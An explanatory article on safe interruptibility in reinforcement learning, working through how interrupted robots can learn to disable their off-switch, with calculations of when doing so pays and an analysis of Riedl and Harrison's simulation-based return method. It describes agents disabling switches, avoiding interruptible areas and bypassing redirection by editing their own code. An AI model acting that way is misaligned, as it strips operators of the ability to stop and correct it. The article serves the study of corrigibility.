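# Reward and value when a reinforcement learning agent resumes after being interrupted

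## Interruption and resumption for an agent that learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and over time adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. When an agent runs a machine among people, somebody has to be able to stop it. In most cases they will also want to restart it and let it continue learning.

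An agent can learn from being interrupted. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that can either stay indoors and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go outdoors and carry boxes in, which is more important and earns a reward of 1. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down quickly and carry it inside, so the robot earns nothing for that trip. An attempt to carry a box therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 for sorting, which gives the robot a reason to stay indoors. The interruptions have changed the task, even though the designers chose suitable rewards and the person was right to step in.

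An interruption occurs when a person or an automatic mechanism temporarily stops the agent or takes control of it. Resumption is when the agent regains control and continues learning, and the restart state is the state of the world at that moment. The off-switch, which several papers call the big red button, is the device that triggers an interruption. A robot that can reach its own off-switch might learn to disable it, which is a safety problem, whereas a robot learning to stay indoors is only a nuisance.

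The designer therefore has to decide what reward the agent receives when someone interrupts it, and where it restarts, so that it learns neither to avoid interruptions nor to seek them. If the person always set the robot down where reward was easy to earn, or gave it a large reward to make up for the lost trip, the robot could learn to go out in the rain in order to be interrupted.

### States, rewards and values

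A state describes the situation at one time step. The warehouse robot's state might include its position, whether it is carrying a box, and whether it is raining. In each state the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Much of the theory assumes a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action.

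The agent's aim is to maximise the sum of its future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the sum stays finite even when the task never ends.

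Discounting also makes a reward worth less the more steps an agent needs to reach it, so how much a poor restart state matters depends heavily on the discount factor, γ. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of an agent that earns a single reward of 1 on reaching its goal. With γ = 0.99, the reward is worth 0.86 to an agent that gets there in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that needs 17. So a robot that a person sets down two steps further from its goal loses about 2 per cent of its expected return. With γ = 0.9, it would lose 19 per cent.

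The value of a state, V(s), is the expected discounted sum of future rewards from state s. The Q-value, Q(s,a), is the same expectation when the agent first takes action a in state s. Both depend on how the agent behaves afterwards, so a value is always defined for a particular policy, often the best one available. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for every step it stays at a workbench. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the value of being at the workbench if the robot never leaves is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

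The effect of resumption on value depends on whether the task is episodic or continuing. In an episodic task, such as a game of chess, the sum of rewards stops when the agent reaches a terminal state, and a new episode begins from some starting state. Where the new episode begins does not affect the values in the last one, because rewards after the terminal state do not count towards them. In a continuing task, the sum of rewards carries on through the interruption. If a robot resumes in a storeroom, that is the next state of the same task, and a bad position there lowers the value of the states and actions that led to it.

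### The Q-learning update

The agent does not know the true values at the start and has to estimate them from experience. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps an estimate for every pair of state and action, in the simplest case in a table. After each step it changes one entry:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,·) − Q(s,a)]

The agent was in state s, took action a, received reward r and arrived in state s′. The term max Q(s′,·) is the highest Q-value among the actions available in s′. The sum r + γ max Q(s′,·) is the target, a new estimate of the value of taking a in s. The bracket is the difference between the target and the old estimate, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of this difference that is added to the old estimate.

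Suppose the robot is in a corridor next to its workbench and moves forward. Its present estimate for that action is 4. The move earns nothing, so r = 0, but it brings the robot to the workbench, where the best action has a Q-value of 10. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5:

target = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

gap = 9 − 4 = 5

new Q-value = 4 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5

If the robot makes the same move again and again, the estimate climbs towards 9 and settles there.

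The corridor has gained value although the robot has never earned a reward for being in it. The next time the robot enters the corridor from the room before it, the corridor's higher value raises the estimate for that room, which eventually settles at 8.1. This process is called value propagation. Each update passes a reward or value back one step, to the preceding state and action. Decreases spread the same way, so if something lowers the value of the workbench, the corridor's value falls next, and then the room's.

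The 10 in the calculation was also an estimate. Q-learning uses its current estimate of the next state's value in place of the rewards that will follow, which is called bootstrapping. The agent can therefore learn after every step, even in tasks that never end, but an error in one state's value spreads to neighbouring states before later experience corrects it.

### Learning about one policy while following another

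An agent that always took the action with the highest estimated value would never find out whether another was better, so learning agents usually take a random action now and then. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes two ways to choose which action's value the update uses for the next state. On-policy learning passes back the value of the action the agent selects, even if that action was an inferior one tried in order to explore. Off-policy learning can pass back the value of the best action instead. The two agree when the agent selects the best action.

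Q-learning is off-policy because of the maximum in its target. Its standard on-policy counterpart is Sarsa, whose target is r + γQ(s′,a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes next. Suppose the robot reaches the workbench and then, as an experiment, turns round and leaves, an action with a Q-value of 8.1. For the move that brought it to the workbench, Q-learning still uses a target of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Sarsa uses a lower target, 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, because the robot then left.

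The same thing happens when a person takes control and makes the machine do things the agent would not have chosen. An on-policy learner counts those forced actions as part of its own behaviour and lowers its values accordingly, while an off-policy learner can ignore them. Orseau and Armstrong used this difference in their proofs, and found that Q-learning already has the property they wanted and that Sarsa has it after a small change.

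This protection is limited because the maximum replaces only the next action, while the next state, s′, enters the update unchanged. If the agent's data show the robot working at its bench at one step and standing in a distant storeroom at the next, with nothing in between, the storeroom's low value lowers the value the agent learns for working. In that case, Q-learning is no safer than Sarsa.

### Shutdown, pause and removal

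People use "switching off" for at least three different events, and they do not pose the same problem to a learning agent.

The first is permanent shutdown. An agent that somebody switches off for good receives no further reward and makes no further updates, so it cannot learn from the event. Resistance would have to come from foresight. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article on an online reference site about AI alignment, describes the difficulty: a system that reasons about consequences, and understands the world well enough to connect its own shutdown with the later failure of its goals, will by default resist. The robot in the warehouse needs no such understanding. It only has to try things and update a table. (Shutdown can become a matter of learning after all if the same agent starts again in a new episode each time, since it then meets the loss of its remaining rewards over and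 over.)

A pause in place, where the machine freezes and later carries on from where it stood, is milder. If the agent's count of time steps also freezes and the world does not change in the meantime, the agent resumes in the same state and has no loss to learn from. If the count keeps running, there is a loss. At γ = 0.9, ten idle steps without reward reduce the value of the workbench robot's position at the start of the pause from 10 to about 3.5. Arbital describes an interruptible agent in terms of this kind of stop, as one that its operators can force to do nothing for a period. Orseau and Armstrong use a wider definition, in which the agent follows a substitute policy during the interruption. That policy may halt all motion, but it may also make the agent step back from the edge of a cliff.

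The third event is an interruption with remote control, in which a person drives or carries the machine somewhere else. The agent loses both time and its place. When it regains control, it may be many steps from any reward and has to make its own way back. The warehouse robot belongs in this category because, although the person shuts it down, it restarts indoors with everything it has learned intact. In this kind of event, people decide the restart state, whether or not they think about it.

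All of this concerns agents that keep learning. An agent with a fixed policy has a learning rate of zero, so no restart state, however bad, can change its Q-values. Orseau and Armstrong point out that a simple solution is therefore to let the agent learn the best policy first and interrupt it only afterwards. They see the real issue in an agent that constantly learns and adapts to a changing environment, because it is interrupted while it is still learning. If people have already interrupted an agent many times during training, fixing its policy also leaves in place whatever it learned from those interruptions.

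### How the question arose

Researchers had worried for some years before 2016 about machines that resist shutdown, mostly highly capable future systems. Orseau, at Google DeepMind, and Armstrong, at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, studied a narrower problem that applies to ordinary learning algorithms. They assumed that the designer has given the agent a correct reward function, and asked how to keep human interventions during learning from biasing the agent towards behaviour nobody wants.

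Their answer was a formal property called safe interruptibility. An agent is safely interruptible if, in the limit, interruptions during learning do not teach it to prevent or seek them. When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with which Armstrong was also associated, announced the paper, it said that even after many interruptions the agent should act as though there would never be another. MIRI presented the work as part of corrigibility, the broader goal of building agents that help their operators to maintain, improve or replace them. Earlier work on corrigibility had looked for agents that are indifferent to a change in their goals, while safe interruptibility has the more modest requirement that they be indifferent to a change in their everyday behaviour.

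A robot that has not learned to avoid its off-switch still needs a working off-switch and someone to press it in time. Much of the press coverage missed this. *The “big red button” is too late*, a critical discussion of the idea, recalls that the 2016 paper was greeted as a possible way to "save the world" from a powerful system out of control, although the paper made no such claim.

An agent that behaves as if it will never be interrupted also does not prepare for interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong acknowledged this in their conclusion, using the example of an agent that its operators interrupt for an hour at two o'clock every night. Such an agent should not resist the interruption, but it should arrange its work to minimize the damage, and they thought this might need a completely different solution.

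Their framework also has no rule for where the agent should be when it regains control, so it restarts wherever the substitute policy leaves it. Riedl and Harrison (2017, revised 2018) called the return of control restoration. They proposed keeping the agent occupied in a simulation during the interruption and returning it to the real world in two phases. They argued against simply handing back control because an agent that resumes far from its reward needs time to get back to it, and earns less on the way than it would have without the interruption.

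## How a poor restart makes disabling the off-switch worthwhile

An interruption can reduce an agent's reward in two ways. The first is lost time, when somebody else controls the machine and the agent's task earns nothing, or less than usual. The second is lost position, when the agent regains control some distance from where it was working and has to walk back before it can earn again.

Either loss can occur without the other. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) describes a test in which an interruption holds the agent in its cell until the episode ends. The agent loses 1 point per step, so its whole loss comes from lost time. If operators instead pause a robot's step count, carry the robot to a storeroom and release it there, its whole loss comes from lost position.

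Remote control usually makes the agent lose both time and position. The lost time grows with the length of the interruption, but the lost position depends only on the restart state. A designer can keep the lost time out of the agent's data by not counting time during the interruption, or by giving the agent a simulation in which it keeps earning reward. The agent still loses position, because neither method returns the machine to where it was.

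### The loss from one restoration

*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) uses a grid in which a robot earns 10 points per step in the cell where it does its job and loses 1 point per step in any other cell. The example below uses those rewards, but its calculations do not come from the paper.

Let γ = 0.9, and let the reward for each step depend on the cell in which the agent ends that step. An agent that stays in the work cell for ever then earns 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 100. For an agent outside the work cell, the value depends on the length of the walk:

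one move away: 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 100

two moves away: −1 + 0.9 × 100 = 89

three moves away: −1 + 0.9 × 89 = 79.1

Now suppose that a person presses the button and drives the robot off. Meanwhile the agent continues in a simulation, where it stays in the work cell and collects 10 points per step. When the person releases the robot, it is three moves from the real work cell. According to the agent's data, it was in the work cell, chose to stay, received −1 and arrived three moves away. With a learning rate of α = 0.1, Q-learning makes this update:

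target = −1 + 0.9 × 79.1 = 70.19

new Q-value of staying = 100 + 0.1 × (70.19 − 100) = 97.02

The maximum in the Q-learning target gives no protection against such a jump.

The target is 29.81 below the old value, entirely because the agent lost its position. If the agent's data had also included the interruption itself, as five steps at −1 each, the target would have been 42.61, a drop of 57.39. Hiding the interruption therefore removes a little under half of the loss here. With a longer interruption, hiding it would remove more of the loss, but the 29.81 would remain.

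A single restoration does not change what the agent does, because its estimate for staying, 97.02, is still far above the 89 that stepping out of the cell and back is worth. The estimate then recovers slowly. Each undisturbed step of work has a target of 10 plus 0.9 times the current estimate, so at this learning rate each step closes only 1 per cent of the remaining gap. Half the gap remains after 69 steps, and if another restoration comes before the estimate has recovered, the losses add up.

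### How many restorations it takes

Let q be the probability, at each step on which the agent chooses to stay in the work cell, that it finds itself three moves away instead. Assume that nobody interrupts it on the way back. The value of the work cell, V, then satisfies:

V = (1 − q)(10 + 0.9V) + q(4.58 + 0.6561V)

The first part covers an ordinary step of work. The second covers a restoration, which starts a sequence of four steps with rewards of −1, −1, −1 and 10. Their discounted sum is 4.58, after which the agent is back in the work cell, and V counts for 0.9⁴ = 0.6561 of its full amount. Solving for V gives:

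V = (10 − 5.42q) / (0.1 + 0.2439q)

V is 100 with no restorations and 86.7 with q = 0.05, or one restoration in 20 steps of work. This loss persists, unlike the dip after a single restoration, because 86.7 is the correct value of working under these conditions.

Suppose the off-switch is in the cell next to the work cell. To disable it, the agent steps across, performs the disabling action and steps back. It spends two steps at −1, and the third step returns it to a work cell from which nobody can remove it any more. If nobody interrupts it on the way, this is worth:

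−1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 100 = 79.1

Leaving the switch alone is better as long as V is above 79.1. The two options are equally good at q ≈ 0.085, or about one restoration every 12 steps of work. If restorations are more frequent, the agent collects more reward by disabling the switch.

The agent can learn to disable the switch by trial and error. If its state includes whether the switch works, the Q-table has separate entries for staying in the work cell with a working switch and with a disabled one. Restorations lower only the first entry. If the agent disables the switch through a random action and carries on working, the second entry rises towards 100. Value propagation then raises the Q-value of disabling the switch towards 89 and that of the step leading to the switch towards 79.1. Once the entry for staying with a working switch falls below 79.1, walking to the switch has the highest Q-value.

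The restart state affects this calculation by changing the length of the walk. The table gives the frequency above which disabling the adjacent switch is worthwhile, for four restart states and two discount factors.

| Restart state | Threshold at γ = 0.9 | Threshold at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| The work cell itself | none | none |
| One move away | one restoration in 4.4 steps | one in 49 |
| Three moves away | one in 12 | one in 146 |
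| Ten moves away | one in 28 | one in 471 |

If the person returns the robot to the work cell and the agent's data contain no record of the interruption, the agent loses nothing, and disabling the off-switch isn't worthwhile however often interruptions occur. Each extra move the robot has to make to get back to the work cell lowers the frequency of interruption at which disabling the switch becomes worthwhile.

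The restart state can also put the switch within reach. Suppose the robot restarts three moves away and the switch is on its route back. It then doesn't need a special trip from the work cell and loses only the one step needed to disable the switch. At γ = 0.9, that lowers the threshold at which disabling becomes worthwhile from one restoration in 12 steps to one in about 22. An operator who parks the robot beside the switch after each interruption would therefore strengthen its incentive to disable the switch, even if this doesn't lengthen the route back.

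### The effect of the discount factor

With the same rewards and layout, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the threshold for a restart three moves away to q ≈ 0.0068, or one restoration in about 146 steps. This is about a twelfth of the frequency needed at γ = 0.9, because a higher γ gives repeated losses more weight relative to a single loss.

Disabling the switch takes two steps, each earning −1 instead of 10, so the agent loses at most 22 points however far ahead it looks. The loss from leaving the switch alone has no such limit, because the restorations continue for as long as the agent works. The next table compares the two losses at a fixed rate of one restoration per 100 steps of work.

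| γ | Cost of disabling the switch | Loss from future restorations at q = 0.01 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20.9 | 2.9 | one in 12 |
| 0.99 | 21.9 | 31.7 | one in 146 |
| 0.999 | 22.0 | 320 | one in about 1,500 |

The agent loses about the same amount by disabling the off-switch in every row, while its loss from restorations grows about tenfold from one row to the next. In the limit, the threshold for q is two thirds of 1 − γ, so it falls to zero as γ approaches 1.

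This follows from a general property of discounted values. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the standard split of a state's value into the average reward per step divided by 1 − γ, a bias term that does not depend on γ, and an error term. A lasting change in average reward alters the first term, which grows without limit as γ approaches 1, while a one-time loss of reward alters only the bias. At q = 0.01 the robot averages 9.68 points per step with a working switch and 10 with a disabled one, and for a sufficiently far-sighted agent that difference of 0.32 outweighs any fixed one-time loss.

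*When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?* (Boone, 2023) gives a simple example with an exact formula for the crossover. One policy earns 1 point at every step. The other earns a one-time bonus of ε_h but earns ε_g less at every step. The first policy is better when ε_g/(1 − γ) > ε_h, or equivalently when γ > 1 − ε_g/ε_h. For the robot, leaving the switch alone saves about 22 points once and loses 0.32 points per step, so the formula gives a crossover at γ ≈ 0.985. The full calculation for the work cell gives almost the same figure.

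A similar calculation exists for permanent shutdown. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers an agent that earns 1 point per step and faces a probability p, at each step, that people will switch it off for good. It can pay a cost C once to remove that risk. Paying is worthwhile if C is below:

C* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

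The first term is what the agent earns from the next step onwards if it is safe, and the second is what it can expect to earn if it leaves the risk in place. With γ = 0.99 and a 1 per cent risk, C* is 48.75, so the agent gains by disabling the off-switch even if it gives up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to do so. With γ = 0.9 and the same risk, C* is negative, so disabling the switch leaves the agent worse off even if it loses only the step this takes.

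Saklakov has powerful future systems in mind and assumes that the action always succeeds. His agent also loses more than one that resumes, because shutdown takes all of its future reward. If the person in the work-cell example switched the robot off permanently, disabling the switch would be worthwhile at γ = 0.9 once the risk of shutdown exceeded one in about 39 steps. For a restoration three moves away, the risk of interruption would have to exceed one in 12. Each interruption takes away less reward than a permanent shutdown, but the agent can learn from it.

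A lower discount factor would therefore give the robot less reason to disable its off-switch, but it would also make the robot worse at its job. At γ = 0.9, a reward 50 steps away is discounted to about 0.5 per cent of its full value, so the robot has little reason to start any task that takes that long.

All of these calculations assume that tampering with the switch carries no penalty of its own. In the work-cell example, the disabling step lowers the agent's total by 1 point, the same as any other step away from work. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) examines a shutdown theorem that similarly assumes the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did to the button. He argues that such theorems need substantial further assumptions before they can support claims about catastrophic risk. The work-cell example is limited in the same way, and a designer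 could try to avoid its result by adding a penalty for disabling the switch.

At γ = 0.9, a penalty of 100 points would be enough to ensure that disabling the off-switch was never worthwhile. At γ = 0.99, however, disabling would still be worthwhile if restorations happened more often than about once every 24 steps, and at γ = 0.999, more often than about once every 267. The penalty is another one-time loss, so repeated losses from restorations can still outweigh it. It also covers only the actions the designer thought of. Riedl and Harrison note that an agent unaware of the button might lock a door or disable the human operator and find that it earns more reward afterwards.

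### What can hide the incentive

An agent that leaves its off-switch alone during training may have no incentive to disable it, or it may have one that it has not yet discovered. Observing the agent's behavior does not reveal which is true.

Riedl and Harrison write that if interruptions are infrequent and the agent can easily return to earning reward, it may never learn to disable the button. Below the threshold frequency, this is because disabling the button is not worthwhile. But q is the interruption rate for one action in one state, so an overall count of interruptions can be misleading. If people stop a robot only twice in a thousand steps, but both times in a corridor it has entered four times, q in that corridor is 0.5.

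Chance also matters, because with a fixed learning rate the estimates keep moving with recent experience. About a dozen restorations in quick succession would lower the Q-value of staying from 100 to below 79.1, even if the long-run rate were well under the threshold.

Disabling the switch is less worthwhile when the switch is farther away. If it is five cells from the work cell, the trip takes ten steps, each with a reward of −1. At γ = 0.9, this trip is worthwhile only if the robot loses its place on more than 58 per cent of its steps at work, and a trip to a switch eight cells away is never worthwhile. Distance deters a far-sighted agent much less. At γ = 0.99, the five-cell trip is worthwhile if restorations occur more often than about once in 28 steps.

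A more distant switch is also harder to find, and how much harder depends on how much the agent explores. Suppose the agent has six actions and takes a random one on a tenth of its steps, and that its current policy always leads back to the work cell. Each action needed to reach and disable the switch then has a 1 in 60 chance. An adjacent switch takes two such actions, one to step to it and one to disable it, so the chance is 1 in 3,600. A switch five cells away in a straight line takes six in a row, so the chance is about 1 in 47 billion. After succeeding once, the agent still has to learn what the work cell is worth with the switch disabled and pass that value back along the route. Riedl and Harrison likewise expected a robot with a more distant button to take substantially longer to discover that disabling it is worthwhile.

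Exploring less can only delay the agent's discovery that disabling the off-switch is worthwhile. The convergence proofs for Q-learning, including Orseau and Armstrong's, require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. An agent that explores enough to be sure of learning its task will therefore also try the disabling action repeatedly, if that action is available.

Sometimes an agent gains more by going where it won't be interrupted than by disabling the switch. In an example by Orseau and Armstrong with γ = 0.5, an agent can earn 1 point per step on a route where interruptions may occur, or 0.9 in a safe state where they never do. Without interruptions, the route is worth 2 and the safe state 1.8. If interruptions force the agent to take a worthless action at least half the time at one point on the route, the route's value falls to 1.75 or less, and the safe state becomes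 the better choice. The robot in the work-cell example would also move if it could earn 8 points per step in a neighbouring cell where nobody ever interrupted it. Moving there is worth 80, slightly more than the 79.1 for disabling the switch. The operators would see no tampering, but the robot would no longer be doing the work they wanted.

The agent may also fail to learn this incentive if it cannot tell whether the switch is disabled. Its Q-table then has a single entry for staying in the work cell, and that entry mixes experience from before and after the disabling. At q = 0.05 the entry starts at 86.7. When the agent disables the switch and returns, the table still uses this entry for staying, so the estimated value of the trip is only 69.4. The reward the agent gains afterwards raises the estimated value of staying rather than that of disabling the switch.

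This protection depends on the learning method. Some methods estimate an action's value from the total reward of the whole trial instead of from the estimated value of the next state. If trials in which the robot disabled the switch end with more reward, those methods credit the disabling action along with everything else the robot did. An agent that remembers past observations may not need to see the switch. Riedl and Harrison warn that it may infer the switch's existence from other observations, and a robot that remembers the operator reaching for the switch and nothing happening has evidence that the switch no longer works.

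## Continuing the task in a simulation and returning in two phases

Riedl and Harrison proposed a method in which the robot finds its own way back to its work after the operator releases it, without learning from the trip. Having the operator drive the robot back before releasing it would be the simplest way to restore its position, but the operator may not know where the work is or may not have time.

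While the operator controls the real machine, the agent continues its task in a simulation and keeps receiving reward there. When the operator releases control, a copy of the agent that cannot learn brings the machine back to the task. The learning agent returns to the real world only after the copy has done this.

### From pressing the switch to resuming

In normal operation, the agent receives sensor data from the real world and its commands drive the real motors. Pressing the off-switch connects the agent to a simulation instead, starting from the state the robot was in. If the robot was in its task cell, the agent continues in the simulated task cell and keeps receiving 10 points per step. Meanwhile, the operator can drive the real robot where it is needed.

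The agent keeps updating its Q-table during this time. It can observe that someone has pressed the button, but the press doesn't change its surroundings or its reward. If it tries to disable the switch, it spends a few steps away from its task and gains nothing.

Phase 1 begins when the operator releases the switch. The method then runs two copies of the agent at once. The physical copy controls the real robot. Its Q-table is frozen, so it follows the policy the agent had already learned. The virtual copy stays in the simulation, where it continues to work, earn reward and learn.

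Phase 2 begins when the physical copy enters a state of maximum observed reward, one that gives the highest single-step reward the agent has ever received. (It is hard to say whether this is the right signal for tasks that run in a cycle.) The method then deletes the physical copy, transfers the virtual copy's Q-table to the robot and reconnects the sensors and motors, so the agent learns from the real world again.

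The work-cell example from the previous section shows what this does to the learning update. Resuming three moves away gave a target of 70.19 for staying in the work cell, against an old estimate of 100. With the two-phase return, the last simulated step and the first real one both take place in the work cell. The agent stays, receives 10 and is still there:

target = 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 100

The target equals the old estimate, so the Q-value does not change. The robot walked three moves, but the data the agent learns from does not include them. If the operator presses the switch again during the walk, the Q-table does not change either, because the physical copy cannot learn and the virtual copy is still working.

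The method targets the difference between the data an interrupted agent sees and the data it would have seen without the interruption, which Leike and colleagues called a core of the problem. The simulation supplies the missing data while the operator is in control, and phase 1 extends the simulation to cover the walk back.

### The experiment

Riedl and Harrison tested the method with a Q-learning agent in the small grid described earlier, where the task cell pays 10 points per step and every other cell pays −1. The agent trained for 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each. Riedl and Harrison compared five cases and reported the total reward for a trial in each case.

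With these rewards, each step away from the task lowers the agent's total by 11 points. A trial spent entirely in the task cell would earn 10,000 points, so subtracting the agent's total from 10,000 and dividing by 11 gives the number of steps it spent away.

| Case | Total reward | Steps away from the task | Off-switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No interruptions | 9,967 | 3 | left alone |
| 2. Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | 395 | left alone |
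| 3. Interruptions during training, no simulation | 9,945 | 5 | disabled |
| 4. Simulation and two-phase return | 9,967 | 3, in the agent's data | left alone |
| 5. Simulation and immediate return | 9,758 | 22 | left alone |

In case 1, the agent uses the three steps to walk from the starting position to the task cell, so the most it can earn is 9,967. Disabling the switch would only have reduced that total.

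The agent in case 2 had finished learning before anyone used the switch, so its losses did not change its behavior. It had never been in a state where the button was pressed, so its Q-values for all such states were still zero. After each press, it therefore moved at random until the operator released the button, then walked back. It lost 392 steps over the 50 presses, nearly eight per press.

In case 3, the operator used the switch while the agent was learning. By trial and error, the agent learned to go to the switch, disable it and then walk to the task cell. This took two more steps than going straight to the task cell, so the agent lost 22 points by disabling the switch.

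Case 4 used the full method. The agent left the switch alone, and the total reward in its data was the same as if nobody had interrupted it. The real robot, however, spent 263 steps either under remote control or on its way back. Including the three steps at the start of the trial, it was away from the task for 266 steps, and rewards based on its actual position would have totaled 7,074.

The robot that disabled its switch in case 3 therefore did more real work than the robot in case 4. The method keeps the work lost to an interruption from affecting what the agent learns, but it isn't meant to recover that work. Total reward is therefore a poor measure of the method's success, and the last column of the table matters more. Leike and colleagues had the same problem in their own test. They scored an agent only on episodes without an interruption, and warned that this measure can fail if the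 agent knows in advance whether it will be interrupted.

### What immediate return cost the agent

An earlier project page described the method without a second phase. In that version, the agent regained control as soon as the operator released the switch, and the page described the agent as indifferent to the button. Case 5 tests that earlier design.

The agent in case 5 also left the switch alone, even though it lost reward by doing so. It spent 19 more steps away from the task than the agent in case 1, which lost it 209 points. Disabling the switch would have lost it 22. An agent that disabled the switch at the start of the trial would have earned 9,945 points, 187 more than the agent in case 5 earned. In 10,000 trials, the agent did not learn that disabling the switch would bring more total reward.

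Riedl and Harrison took the result as a sign that an agent could learn to disable the switch under these conditions, and as the reason for having two phases. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why the agent in case 5 failed to learn what the agent in case 3 learned in the same grid.

One possible reason is the discount factor. Q-learning maximises discounted reward, not the total for the trial. The 209 points are spread over about 1,000 steps, or 0.21 points per step. At γ = 0.9, a lasting loss of 0.21 points per step lowers the agent's value by 2.1, far less than the roughly 22 points it loses by disabling the switch. The two losses are about equal at γ = 0.99, so at lower values of γ the agent in case 5 got more discounted reward by leaving the switch alone.

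In case 3 the losses were much larger, because no simulation hid the time under remote control. If the interruptions took up about as many steps as in case 4, the agent would have lost about 2.9 points per step for as long as the switch worked. Disabling the switch is then worthwhile for any discount factor above roughly 0.87. An agent with a discount factor between 0.87 and 0.99 would disable the switch in case 3 and leave it alone in case 5, as happened in the experiment.

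The agent may also have had an incentive to disable the switch but been slow to learn it. The 19 lost steps are fewer than the 50 presses in each trial, so most presses can't have lost the agent any steps when it resumed. With losses this small and irregular, the Q-values of working with the switch enabled and with it disabled take a long time to separate. Either way, an agent with immediate return might learn to disable the switch in a different grid.

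The agent left the switch alone with or without the second phase, so the only experimental evidence for that phase is the 209 points the agent lost without it. All five cases took place in one small grid with one source of positive reward, where the way back to the task is short and easy to learn. Riedl and Harrison acknowledge this and say that further experiments are needed in worlds with more visual detail and with agents that use neural networks instead of a Q-table.

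### How closely the simulation has to match

The method assumes that the agent cannot tell the simulation from the real world. This is easy in a grid, where a program can reproduce every cell exactly. For a robot with a camera, the simulation would have to show the room the robot was in, with the same people and objects, from the moment the operator pressed the switch.

The simulation must match the real task's rewards as well as its appearance. If the simulated work cell gave 9 points per step instead of 10, then at γ = 0.9 the agent would lose about 6.5 points in a ten-step interruption, compared with the 29.81 it lost by resuming three moves from its work. At this discount factor, that loss is too small to make disabling the switch worthwhile, however often people interrupt the robot. At γ = 0.99, however, disabling an adjacent switch becomes worthwhile once the robot spends more than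 about a fifth of its time in the simulation. If the simulation gave higher rewards than the real task, the agent could instead learn to seek interruption.

If the simulation gives exactly as much reward as the real world, an agent that learns only from reward loses nothing by being in it, even if it can tell the two apart. For such an agent, matching the rewards matters more than matching the appearance. Appearance matters more for an agent that plans towards a real-world result, because simulated work does not contribute to that result.

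Many agents could probably tell the simulation from the real environment. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's history can be useful even when it observes the whole physical state, because past transitions help identify how its environment behaves. A robot with a memory might notice that it always stops a little sooner after braking in the simulation than on a real floor. The Q-learning agent in the grid could not have used such a clue, because its choices depended only on its current state.

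Differences also build up while the two worlds run side by side. Suppose a warehouse robot sorts 30 boxes in the simulation while an operator controls the real robot. When the agent returns to the real warehouse, those 30 boxes are still unsorted. If its state includes the number of boxes waiting, that number jumps, even though the robot is in exactly the right place. Its battery level or the time on a clock would jump too. To hide such a jump, the designers would have to make the real world match the simulated one or leave these things out of the agent's state, which would make it worse at its job. In Riedl and Harrison's grid, the robot's work made no lasting changes that could differ between the two worlds.

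When the method transfers the virtual copy's Q-table to the real robot, it also transfers anything the copy learned from errors in the simulation. With a table, an error affects the states the copy visited and spreads from there by value propagation. A neural network uses the same weights for many states, so an error in the simulation could also change the robot's behaviour in states the copy never visited. A long interruption gives these errors more time to accumulate. Freezing the virtual copy as well would prevent this, but the agent would then learn nothing until the robot resumed its task.

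### Finding the way back with a frozen policy

Phase 1 works only if the agent's policy at the moment of release is good enough to get the robot back to a state of maximum observed reward. Riedl and Harrison assume that interruptions are rare enough for the agent to have explored a good deal before anyone needs to use the switch.

That is a strong assumption for a robot that is still learning. A robot new to its task is more likely to do something that calls for an interruption, and it has learned the fewest routes. The operator may make things worse by driving it to a safe place that it has never visited. There its Q-values are all the same, so it has to move at random. A robot that starts at the closed end of a corridor, ten cells from familiar ground, and moves back or forth at random needs about 100 steps on average to get out. It will need as many the next time, because the physical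 copy did not learn from the trip.

A frozen policy can also get stuck. Suppose the action with the highest Q-value is to move right in one cell and to move left in the cell to its right. An agent that was still learning would lose a point at every step, and its estimates for these two actions would fall until another action had a higher estimate. The physical copy makes no updates, so it moves back and forth between the two cells until somebody intervenes. Meanwhile, the virtual copy earns 10 points per step in the simulation, and nothing in its reward shows that the real robot is stuck. Designers would need a separate check on the real robot, such as a time limit on phase 1 after which the operator takes over again.

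One-step Q-learning also does not strictly require freezing the physical copy. The walk back consists of ordinary moves in the real world, and an agent that learned from them would get correct values for the cells along the way. The jump from the work cell to the restart state causes the harm, so a method could leave out the jump and keep the walk. But some algorithms estimate a value from the total reward over a long series of steps. For them, the walk itself could lower the value of what came before it, so freezing the copy is more cautious.

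The policy that steers the robot back is the same policy that the operator interrupted. If the operator stopped the robot because it was about to cross a walkway full of people, the robot may head for the same walkway when it returns. The agent will not have learned to avoid the walkway, because the method removes the interruption from its data. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which discusses controls for large groups of AI agents, recommends that any interruption mechanism include safe resumption procedures, so that the activity can continue if an analysis finds that there was no good reason to stop it. Riedl and Harrison's method does not include such an analysis, and releasing the switch always starts the return. Operators could do the analysis before they release the switch, since the simulation can run for as long as they need.

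### Access to the agent's own code

The circuits or code that redirect the sensors and motors sit between the agent and its body. Riedl and Harrison assume that the agent can neither observe nor change them. They write that the method would not guarantee safety if the agent could inspect and modify its own code. Such an agent could remove the redirection without going near the physical button, and would then keep control of the real motors when somebody pressed the button.

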